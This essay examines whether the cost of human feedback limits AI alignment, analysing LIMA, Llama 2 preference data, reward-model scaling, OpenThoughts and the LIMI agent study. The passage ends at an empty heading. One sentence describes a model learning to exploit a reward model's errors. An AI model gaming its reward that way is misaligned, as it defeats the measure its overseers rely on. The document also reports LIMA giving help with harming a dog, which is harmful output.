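# Small curated datasets and the cost of human feedback in AI alignment

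## What it means for the cost of human feedback to bind

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Most current methods depend on human feedback, which is anything people supply to shape or check a model's behaviour, such as written examples, comparisons, grades, corrections or scoring guides. This feedback takes time and money, and a single judgement tends to cost more as AI systems take on work that only specialists can assess. For example, almost anyone can see whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip, but it takes a lawyer to judge a legal memo.

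Researchers disagree about whether the cost of human feedback limits how well developers can align their systems. They often conflate three questions: how many examples training needs, how many human hours those examples take, and whether more hours would produce a better-aligned system. A developer might need very few examples but pay heavily for each, or might spend heavily on feedback and find that the last million dollars did not improve alignment.

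### How human feedback enters training

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. All later training is called post-training, and people contribute to it in several ways.

People can give feedback by writing demonstrations, which are examples of good responses that the model learns to imitate, or by making preference comparisons, in which they read two responses and pick the better one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that comparisons are preferred because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a response, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one. The comparisons usually train a separate reward model, which predicts human judgements and scores new outputs in people's place. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce outputs that score well.

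Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this could work for complex behaviour, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. The reward model gave each clip a total score R, and training fitted the scores to the human choices through this rule:

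P(a person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Two clips with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and the more one clip outscores the other, the more likely a person is to prefer it. Because the reward model does most of the scoring, people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. They had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they used only comparisons from the beginning, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

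A person can also grade outputs against a rubric, which lists what a good response must contain. Or people can write the rubric and have an AI judge apply it, so that human labour goes into the criteria instead of the individual grades. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes this as a way to bring reinforcement learning to scientific reasoning or creative writing, where answers can't be checked automatically.

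The last stage is checking the model after training. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, for example, includes safety evaluations, cybersecurity tests, a broad alignment assessment and a section on users' experiences. Feedback at this stage helps developers make decisions about release and safeguards.

Lambert notes that humans were once the only source of good enough answers and reliable judgements, but that this changed as models improved. AI labellers now do part of the work at a fraction of the price. Manning's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI-generated preferences are consistent but more biased.

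### What the bill consists of

A simple identity gives the cost of human judgement:

C = N × f × h × w

The cost of human feedback is N × f × h × w, where N is the number of cases that need a judgement, f is the share that go to a human, h is the hours a person spends on each, and w is the cost of an hour. Without w, the product is the total in human hours. A case can be a demonstration to write, a pair to compare or a long piece of work to grade. If a project uses several kinds of feedback, its total is the sum of the totals for each kind. N also has to include work that never reaches the final model. Lambert warns buyers of preference data to expect to throw out a good part of the early batches.

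*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used an early version of the identity, calculating human time as the time per label multiplied by the number of labels. In its experiments, a person watched an agent play Atari games and blocked actions that counted as catastrophes, until a classifier had seen enough to take over. In Pong, each observation took 0.8 seconds to label, the classifier needed 120 examples of catastrophes, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, which comes to about four hours. The paper also calculated that if the agent already knew to avoid the catastrophe, so that only one observation in 100,000 showed one, the classifier would need 110 days of labelling to learn the same simple concept.

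The value of h depends on how much a person must read and what they must produce. Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute to make a categorical judgement, and about six minutes when they also explained their reasons aloud. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds, or about 0.12 hours, to choose between two long responses to a difficult query. Marking specific passages as well added only 9% to that time, probably because they had already read the responses carefully.

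Expertise raises w, and sometimes h. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in about 242 hours, or roughly five minutes each. The study valued their time at $48,500, or about $16 a judgement. The lawyers' time was expensive, but each judgement did not take long. Medical labelling can be more expensive and take longer. *Metric Match* (2026) cites labelling by oncologists at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours.

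### High costs and binding costs

A cost binds when it limits the result, so that more money or expert hours would make the system materially better. A cost can be high without binding, because whether it binds depends on the marginal value, or how much one more expert hour would improve the system.

In economics, a shadow price is the change in the best achievable outcome when a constraint moves slightly (Atkinson, *Shadow Prices*). If the shadow price is zero, the constraint does not bind, however large the bill. *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (Rodrik, 2013) similarly argues that, in economic reform, the largest distortion need not be the most binding one. Abolishing a huge tax on aircraft manufacturing would do little for growth in a poor country that makes hardly any aircraft.

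Comparing the cost of human feedback with the cost of computing doesn't show whether feedback limits the research. In the 2017 experiments on Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Feedback cost more, but $36 was far too little to hold the research back.

The shadow price of an expert hour is hard to observe from outside a laboratory, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, list four signs that a shortage of skills is holding back an economy. Skilled workers earn a high premium, growth responds to changes in the supply of skills, firms try to work around the shortage, and industries that need few skilled people do better than those that need many. By analogy, if expert feedback is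 a binding constraint in AI development, laboratories should pay steeply for it, models should improve when they get more of it, developers should look for substitutes, and abilities that a computer can check should advance faster than abilities that only people can grade. Some of these signs are weak evidence on their own. An oncologist's fee mostly reflects what oncologists earn elsewhere, and developers may use AI feedback simply because it is cheap. The improvement from added expert hours comes closest to measuring the shadow price directly.

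Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, measured something close to this in dollars, using three small open models. They trained the models on preference data either from people, at an estimated $1.30 an example, or from other AI models, at one or two cents. An AI judge then compared each trained model's responses with reference responses. The table shows how one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, performed as it learned to summarise from human data.

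| Human-labelled examples | Estimated cost | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

For summaries, spending the first few hundred dollars on human labels made results worse. Increasing the spending from $7,800 to $13,000 improved results by ten percentage points, and the next $2,600 added one more. AI-generated data gave better results than any of these amounts for a few hundred dollars, so the cost of human labels was high but did not bind.

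For general helpfulness, however, AI-generated data stopped helping early, while the best human dataset kept improving the models and, at $13,000, overtook the best AI-data result for two of the three. A developer that wanted the most helpful model therefore had a reason to pay for human data, but had to choose it carefully. Another human dataset, which inferred preferences from Reddit scores, made all three models worse. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the AI data came from a generator of similar size, so the dollar figures can't be assumed to apply to frontier systems.

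A laboratory with plenty of money can still be short of experts or time. Lambert describes data suppliers that cannot find enough people, and buyers who must reserve work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. A typical contract delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Preference data work best when they compare outputs from the current family of models, so a delay can leave the developer with judgements of a model it has since replaced.

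### The premises in dispute

The argument that human cost need not limit alignment has three premises, and each lowers one factor in the identity.

One premise is that few examples suffice, which lowers N. Its best-known support comes from *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant on 1,000 demonstrations and proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

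Another premise is that AI assistance shortens review, which lowers h. For example, a critic model points out flaws in another model's output so that the human reviewer doesn't have to find them alone.

The remaining premise is that experts need to see only the hard cases, which lowers f. This depends on routing, the step that decides whether a human or an AI labels each case.

The opposing claim is that long tasks push the factors back up. An AI agent working for hours leaves a trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, tool calls, results and messages, which somebody has to read. Christiano and colleagues found that even for clips lasting seconds, judging time grew roughly in line with length beyond a certain minimum. Specialised work also needs reviewers who understand it, which raises w. N may rise too, if a single judgement of the final result reveals too little about which step went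 wrong and training needs judgements of individual steps. ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* goes further and predicts that high-quality human data will become the bottleneck for AI progress. The title's comparison with compute only establishes that the cost is high, and whether it binds depends on what additional data would add.

An example shows how much is at stake. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

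| Situation | N | f | h | w | Human hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, simple comparisons | 50,000 | 100% | 0.1 | $30 | 5,000 | $150,000 |
| Long expert tasks | 50,000 | 100% | 8 | $150 | 400,000 | $60 million |
| Long tasks, few examples | 1,000 | 100% | 8 | $150 | 8,000 | $1.2 million |
| The same, with review time halved | 1,000 | 100% | 4 | $150 | 4,000 | $600,000 |
| The same, with 7% sent to humans | 1,000 | 7% | 4 | $150 | 280 | $42,000 |

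Moving from short comparisons to long expert tasks multiplies the cost by 400. Under the three premises together, the cost then falls by a factor of more than 1,400, to less than that of the original short comparisons. This reduces the work from about 200 people working full time for a year to one person working for seven weeks.

The identity is true by definition, so long as h and w are averages over the cases that people actually judge. Multiplying the savings together also assumes that lowering one factor leaves the others unchanged, which is doubtful. Routing sends experts the hard cases, which probably take longer. If the 70 cases left in the last row need 16 hours each and AI assistance doesn't help with them, the bill is $168,000, four times the figure in the table. Similarly, if experts must read ten candidates to find each excellent example, a small dataset of 1,000 examples requires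 people to judge 10,000 cases. The Pong calculation has the same problem, because a better-behaved agent made each useful example far harder to find.

None of this raises the cost back to $60 million. It rises more if a whole premise fails. If training needs all 50,000 cases, for example, the bill is $2.1 million even with the other two savings. The table's comparison also holds only if each way of working on the long tasks produces an equally good system. If the $42,000 version behaves worse than the $60 million version would have, the cost of human feedback still binds, because more expert hours would have produced a better result.

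## Whether a thousand good examples can make an assistant

The idea that a few examples are enough goes back to one 2023 experiment. Developers at the time usually trained assistants on instruction datasets with up to millions of examples, then used reinforcement learning on large amounts of human feedback. Zhou and colleagues instead trained LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, to imitate 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They called the assistant LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment".

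### What went into the thousand examples

The researchers wanted varied prompts, with answers in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. They took 750 examples from the web: 400 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum where people write stories on a given premise. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, editing some to match.

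The researchers chose their examples carefully. They took popular Stack Exchange questions across 174 subject areas and kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10. They then filtered out answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. On Reddit, jokes often get more votes than serious replies, so they picked those examples by hand.

Unpaid volunteers did most of the human work behind LIMA. Some had already written the forum answers, and others had voted on them. A developer who needs 1,000 excellent legal memos probably has no such archive to draw on. The researchers' own share was modest, since writing 200 answers at, say, an hour each would take one person five weeks. But Zhou and colleagues name the mental effort of building such examples, and the difficulty of scaling it up, as the main limitation of their method. They also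 had to choose by hand which version of the model to keep, using 50 further prompts, because the usual automatic measure of how well a model predicts text did not track the quality of LIMA's answers.

### How LIMA compared with other assistants

The test set had 300 prompts. A separate group of the paper's authors wrote 230 of them, and the rest came from Reddit. For each prompt, crowd workers saw one answer from LIMA and one from another model, and either chose the better answer or called it a tie.

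| LIMA compared with | LIMA's answer equal or preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% |

DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, so LIMA's result against it was surprising. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples, which is a cleaner test because only the training data differed. However, the percentages count ties in LIMA's favour. LIMA was competitive with the products of early 2023, but it didn't match GPT-4, then the strongest model available, which won outright 57% of the time.

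The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They judged that 44 met the requirements of the prompt, including 25 they rated excellent. Of 20 answers to kinds of request with no close match in the training data, 16 met the requirements, so LIMA was not just copying formats it had seen.

None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation, and in six of ten live conversations the model failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, ten of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained the model again from the start. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. The test covered only ten conversations, but the improvement is large, and it is the paper's best evidence that a few examples can bring out an ability the base model already has.

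LIMA did worse on safety. Thirteen of the training examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA answered safely 80% of the time, but it handled only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent safely. It had most trouble when the intent was implicit. When one prompt described a plan to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. An assistant that helps with four malicious requests in ten isn't reliably aligned. But LIMA was trained on only thirteen refusal examples, so this doesn't show how a small dataset aimed at safe conduct would do.

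To see what made the dataset work, Zhou and colleagues trained smaller, 7-billion-parameter models on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange's varied questions also gave better results than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Increasing the number of examples, even 16-fold, made no visible difference.

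Much of the case for small datasets depends on that last result, but the experiment was narrow. All the added examples came from one source and were of the same general kind. The grader scored helpfulness on chat prompts, so the test could miss improvements that don't make an answer sound more helpful.

### The step from style to small datasets

Zhou and colleagues base their case for small datasets on the superficial alignment hypothesis. They reason that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to teach it. They tested this prediction and took LIMA's success as strong support for the hypothesis.

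Either the hypothesis or the claim about dataset size could be true without the other. A small dataset might be enough for chat even if post-training teaches real abilities in mathematics or law. Or the hypothesis might be true and training might still need many examples, because an assistant has to learn many behaviours that each need their own demonstrations. LIMA's results fit this second possibility fairly well. The model needed 30 dialogues to converse reliably, and as few as six examples could determine whether it could write text with a complex structure. A product that has to behave well in thousands of different situations could need many examples even if each situation requires only a few.

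### What happens on tasks with right answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA's evaluation mostly tested chat, where style counts for a lot. They turned to tasks that a computer can score: grade-school mathematics, coding, following precise instructions, and questions that take several steps to answer. They trained models from three families on between 100 and 10,000 examples, as far as the data went, and found that accuracy P rose with the number of examples D as a power law:

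P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant that depends on the model and the task. Under this rule, every tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 5, for example, the factor would be about 1.6. The rule must eventually fail, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but within the tested range accuracy did not plateau at 1,000 examples.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to sort the errors made by models trained on different amounts of data. Errors of style and format had mostly gone after 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew. The researchers also point out that reasoning errors track the total number of mistakes more closely than formatting errors do. In mathematics, though, the difference is slight (an r² of 0.98 against 0.93), so the continued fall in reasoning errors is better evidence than this correlation.

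In their most telling experiment, they trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They scored both models for accuracy and had GPT-4o pick the better answer, using the instructions from the LIMA study.

| Task and measure | LIMA's 1,000 examples | 1,000 task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Mathematics, comparisons won | 84.4% | 0.24% |
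| Multi-step questions, accuracy | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions, comparisons won | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the model that was usually wrong won nearly all the comparisons because the judge, an AI system, preferred its chatty answers. People who checked the calculations might have chosen differently. On the multi-step questions, the judge preferred the more accurate model. Still, a high win rate can hide poor reasoning, which weakens the inference from LIMA's win rates to its general abilities.

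In the same table, a thousand examples of the right kind gave about three times the accuracy of a thousand general ones in mathematics, and about 1.7 times on the multi-step questions. Small datasets can therefore help, but one small, general dataset is not enough for every task.

Two of the paper's three authors worked at Scale AI, and the third did the research while there. Scale AI sells human-labelled data, so it has an interest in the finding that more data helps. The models and benchmarks were public, so others can easily check the result. Critics of the paper's conclusion have since accepted that a few examples do not take a model to its best performance.

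### How much information a model has to be given

Those critics are Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They argue that the dispute persisted because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", and they replace both with a quantity that can at least be bounded. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is the length of the shortest computer program P that reaches that score:

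C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Take the task of solving 90% of grade-school mathematics problems. A program that did this from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to understand English, plan a solution and calculate. With a language model to call on, it could be much shorter. The conditional form of the definition therefore gives the program free access to the model's weights, θ:

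C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

C(T_δ | θ) measures how much information must be added to the model θ to reach the score δ on task T. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ | θ) is small even though C(T_δ), the information needed without the model, is large.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones, and the length of the shortest they found is an upper limit on the true minimum. Some programs contained a compressed prompt with a few worked examples. Others contained compressed training data, which the program used to train the model before answering. The longest contained an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained beforehand.

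The base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small image, raised it to 78.4%. Another program of about 500 bytes raised a smaller model's English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard score for translations. A model couldn't learn arithmetic or French from so little, so the base models must already have had most of the ability.

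This also partly answers Raghavendra and colleagues. A model can need very little information to do a task well but much more to do it as well as possible. Raising the score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as large, and even the largest programs didn't improve much on that. For another model, SmolLM3, mathematics scores kept rising until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. Full post-training then raised the model's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, although the post-training data included the benchmark's training set, which may explain part of the gain.

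Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program and say that they don't count the procedure that produced it. Their measure therefore doesn't show how much the program cost to produce. Their methods drew on datasets of worked examples and tried many settings, and an adapter can take up very little space even after training on thousands of examples.

In mathematics, the search needs little human time because a computer can mark the answers. For legal memos, a lawyer would have to score the output of every candidate program. Suppose a developer tried 50 programs and had lawyers grade 100 memos from each. At about five minutes a judgement, the rate in *JudgmentBench*, the grading would take more than 400 hours, however short the winning program was. A short program is therefore good evidence that the model already has the ability, but much weaker evidence that drawing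 the ability out will take little human time.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

LIMA used only demonstrations, which are the smaller part of the data developers have collected. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives unusually full figures. Meta's researchers agreed with the LIMA study about demonstrations. Their results improved when they set aside millions of examples from other sources and used several thousand better ones of their own. They stopped collecting at 27,540 demonstrations. By then, the model's answers were often as good as the human annotators' in a check of 180 examples, so there was less point in paying people to write more.

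Meta moved its annotators to preference comparisons instead, and collected 1,418,091 of them, or about 51 for every demonstration. Public datasets brought the total to 2.9 million. One company's experience in 2023 doesn't prove that a good assistant needs a million comparisons, since Meta might have done nearly as well with fewer. But it does mean that LIMA's 1,000 examples can't represent all the human feedback behind a commercial assistant.

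Comparisons also have to be renewed, which makes them closer to a running cost. As the Llama 2 chat models improved, their answers changed, and a reward model trained on the old answers became less accurate, so Meta gathered new comparisons every week. A set of demonstrations can be a one-off expense because it doesn't go out of date in this way. Lambert explains that developers apply demonstrations directly to the base model, so it doesn't matter which model's outputs people were looking at when they wrote them. He puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. It is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

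*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) makes the LIMA and Llama 2 results easier to reconcile. It varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons within fixed totals of 100 to 20,000 examples, using more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger totals, it was better for most of the examples to be comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations.

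Dropping demonstrations altogether was a mistake, especially in mathematics. The base models often answered with a single word or phrase, and comparisons alone did not teach them to set out their steps in the required format. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations fixed this and raised scores on mathematical benchmarks by 15 to 20%. LIMA's thousand examples are thus in the range where demonstrations help most, because they make a base model behave like an assistant. After that, the budget is better spent on comparisons.

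The prices that Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter gathered also show that using more examples need not take much more human time. Published estimates for human work were $0.50 to $1 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. GPT-4o produced mathematics demonstrations for about a quarter of a cent each. If accuracy keeps rising with more examples, as the power law describes, and a model can write them, the extra examples add to computing costs but hardly at all to the cost of human work. This requires the model's examples to be good enough. The human prices are also for ordinary annotation, and a specialist would charge far more.

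### What more comparisons buy

At the end of the Llama 2 project, the reward models were still getting more accurate with each batch of comparisons, which Meta's researchers took as a sign that more annotation would help. But more data could not fix all of the remaining errors. The helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices 81% of the time when they thought one response was significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they could barely tell the two apart. Annotators also agree with each other less on such close pairs.

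Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how fast the benefit should grow. Suppose that the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve. A dataset of M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, so even perfect use of it can do no better than to find the best of those. The best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average by roughly the square root of 2 log n, measured in standard deviations. The improvement that comparisons can support therefore grows very slowly:

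improvement ∝ √(min{log M, K})

K is how far training may move the model from its starting point. It matters because a reward model only approximates what people want. If training moves the model too far using a reward model built from too few comparisons, the model learns to exploit the reward model's errors, and real quality stalls or falls. More comparisons let developers move the model further before this happens.

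The researchers tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model in place of human judges. The formula fitted well, and much better than one in which the benefit grows in proportion to M or its square root. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly.

By the formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by about 41%. The millionth comparison adds roughly 1/1,400 of what the thousandth added. This marginal gain is close to the shadow price of a human judgement, and it suggests that a developer with a dataset like Meta's gains almost nothing from one more ordinary comparison. The formula also fits Meta's observation that accuracy hadn't levelled off, because a logarithmic curve keeps rising, though more and more slowly.

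The formula assumes that the developer chooses which responses to compare without knowing where the reward model is weak. It also comes from a setting with one consistent judge, while people's judgements differ. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit of more data depends heavily on what the comparisons are meant to teach. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using readers' votes as the preferences. With more data, the models steadily improved at spotting answers with deliberate flaws. The largest model also kept improving at recognising correct answers in mathematics, code and other subjects, while the smallest did not.

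On matters of taste, such as which of two chat responses people liked better, more data didn't help at any model size. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict between the votes and the tests. Their models relied less on an answer's length and formatting as training went on, while crowd workers and AI judges often reward both. Correcting for style explained part of the result, but the models still didn't improve with more data. When people want different things, collecting more votes can't settle who is right.

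Forum votes cost AI developers very little and can replace some paid work. Wang and colleagues further trained their largest vote-trained model on about 7,000 comparisons. Its accuracy at judging code was 69%, compared with 61% for a model not trained on the votes. With about 800,000 comparisons, the advantage shrank to around one percentage point.

Carefully checked comparisons seem to be far more useful than average ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled tens of millions of preference pairs from public sources. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their initial reward model. After people and AI systems had checked and corrected the pairs, adding more kept helping, and about 290,000 were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. In a smaller experiment, data selected by AI models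 alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human selection raised it by 2.3.

They also varied how the human annotators worked. The same people labelled three similar sets of pairs, each under different conditions.

| What the annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
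| Also AI-written notes on what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and AI tools, with strict rules for checking facts and code | 74.2 |

The sets themselves differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from quick labels could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain from thorough checking is too large to be chance. Liu and colleagues got a better reward model by putting more work into each judgement, which raises h in the cost identity. A developer who cuts N by using only excellent examples may therefore also raise h, in which case human hours will fall proportionally less than the number of examples.

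## Small datasets for reasoning and agent skills

Since 2025, several teams have reported that a thousand examples or fewer are also enough for multi-step work, such as proofs and long programming jobs. Results about chat might not carry over to such work, because an early mistake can ruin everything built on it, whereas a chat answer can be partly wrong and still help someone.

### Reasoning with a thousand examples

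In 2025, two teams argued that small datasets can improve a model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues built LIMO from 817 examples of mathematical reasoning, and Muennighoff and colleagues built s1 from about 1,000 examples. Both teams chose hard, high-quality problems by hand. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 45.8 percentage points from LIMO's examples, with about 1% of the usual amount of data.

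In more than 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to imitate reasoning written by a larger "teacher" model. Average scores kept rising as they increased the number of examples from 316 to 31,600. The same small model also did better when trained on their data than on LIMO's examples or a version of s1's.

The table shows how their successive releases scored on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

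| Dataset | Examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3% | 53.7% |

Size explains only part of this. The last dataset was only about 20% larger than the one before, but it had better questions and a better teacher, and the AIME score rose by almost 15 points. The small-data researchers are right that careful selection matters. Guha and colleagues got about five points more from the two best sources of coding questions than from a mixture of 16 sources. But they found no sign that the gains stop near a thousand examples.

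The extra examples needed hardly any human labelling. The teacher model wrote 16 answers to each question, and throwing out answers that looked wrong made no clear difference. Questions written by AI models worked about as well as questions written by people. A million such examples could take fewer hours of human labelling than choosing LIMO's 817 did.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was also already capable before Guha and colleagues began. Its developers had post-trained it to follow instructions, and it could solve 71% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, though only 8% of the problems on AIME 2025. A thousand examples can plausibly teach such a model to reason at length with mathematics it already knows.

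### How LIMI trained an agent on 78 examples

Xiao and colleagues then applied the idea to agents, which have to plan, use tools and recover from errors during long tasks. They trained a model called LIMI ("Less Is More for Intelligent Agency") on 78 trajectories from software development and scientific research.

Sixty of the tasks came from the real work of professional developers and researchers. For the other 18, the team had GPT-5 write several thousand tasks based on code changes in popular open-source projects, then kept those that best fitted the two kinds of work.

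Four PhD students then worked through all 78 tasks with GPT-5 in SII CLI, a command-line tool that lets a model edit files, run programs and look things up. GPT-5 did the tasks while the students gave feedback and clarified what they wanted, and they repeated each task until it succeeded. The successful trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest had 152,000. Although the dataset has only 78 examples, it contains about 3.3 million tokens.

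In describing their data collection, Xiao and colleagues measure the trajectories in tokens, not human hours. If each one took a student ten hours, including failed attempts, collecting them all would take 780 hours, or about 20 weeks of work for one person. At 40 hours each, it would take a year and a half. Either is affordable for a large company, but the number of examples alone isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

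The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, by training it further to imitate the trajectories. Their main test was AgencyBench, a set of long tasks in the same two areas. The score averages three measures: how many requirements the agent meets in its first response, how often it succeeds within three rounds, and how many of those rounds it leaves unused.

GLM-4.5 scored 45.1% before the LIMI training and 73.5% after it. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on three other datasets instead, it scored 47.8% with 10,000 coding trajectories, 36.7% with 7,610 web trajectories, and 29.2% with 260 trajectories from a third collection. At one point the paper gives LIMI's lead over the 10,000-example version as 53.7 percentage points, but the lead is 25.7 points, or about 54% in relative terms.

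### How far LIMI's gain carries

A gain of 28 points from 78 examples is remarkable, but the test suited LIMI unusually well. The paper lists only ten AgencyBench tasks, although each can have several parts. The agent also worked in SII CLI, the same tool the team had used to collect the training data.

One of the ten test tasks is building a web version of the board game Gomoku, starting with the basic rules and ending with a strong computer opponent. The paper also uses a Gomoku task with the same stages as an example of a user query. The caption doesn't indicate whether that query was among the 78 used for training. If it was, part of the test measured recall of the training data.

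Largely the same group built the dataset, the tool and the benchmark. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) expands the benchmark to 138 tasks, and nine of its 14 authors also worked on LIMI. Researchers often build a benchmark for the problem they are working on, so the overlap isn't evidence of bad faith, but it makes results on other people's benchmarks more important.

Results on the expanded benchmark also suggest that a familiar agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, can raise a model's score. Li and colleagues ran the same models in different frameworks. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 50.8% in their own framework and 71.3% in the one made by Anthropic, the model's developer. The test covered only ten scenarios, but the 20-point difference came from changing the framework, without any training.

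Xiao and colleagues also tested LIMI on other benchmarks, which cover simulated customer service, coding, data science and scientific computing. They report averages of 57.2% for LIMI and 43.0% for GLM-4.5, but these include the three AgencyBench measures, so they are weak evidence of whether the gain generalises. The 57.2% figure also appears to be a mistake, because LIMI's ten scores average 54.0%. The table leaves out AgencyBench and averages the other seven scores.

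| Test | GLM-4.5 | LIMI |
|---|---|---|
| AgencyBench, with SII CLI | 45.1% | 73.5% |
| Seven other scores, with SII CLI | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| Seven other scores, without SII CLI | 48.7% | 49.7% |

Outside AgencyBench, the gain shrinks from 28 points to about three and a half, or about one point without the tool. Xiao and colleagues report LIMI's average without the tool as 50.0%, slightly above the average calculated from the individual scores. GLM-4.5 trained on the 260 trajectories did badly on AgencyBench but averaged 43.5% on the seven other scores, only two points behind LIMI.

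The paper also credits the tool with adding 7.2 points to LIMI's performance, but this compares an average that includes AgencyBench with one that leaves it out. On the same seven scores, both models did worse with the tool, GLM-4.5 by 6.5 points and LIMI by 4.2. Some of what LIMI learned may therefore have been how to work in SII CLI, a useful skill but a much narrower one than the general "agency" the paper describes.

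The comparison with 10,000 examples also cannot show that a small dataset is better than a large one, because the larger datasets came from other models and tools and covered different tasks. To separate the effect of quantity from that of quality, the team would have to compare 78 of its own trajectories with several hundred more of the same kind.

LIMI also had a strong starting point. GLM-4.5's developers had built it for agentic work, and Xiao and colleagues cite a 90.6% success rate for its tool calls. In their main AgencyBench comparison, it was already the best of the models they had not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the smaller GLM-4.5-Air on the same 78 examples doubled its score from 17.0% to 34.3%, still well below what GLM-4.5 scored without them.

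### What larger agent datasets add

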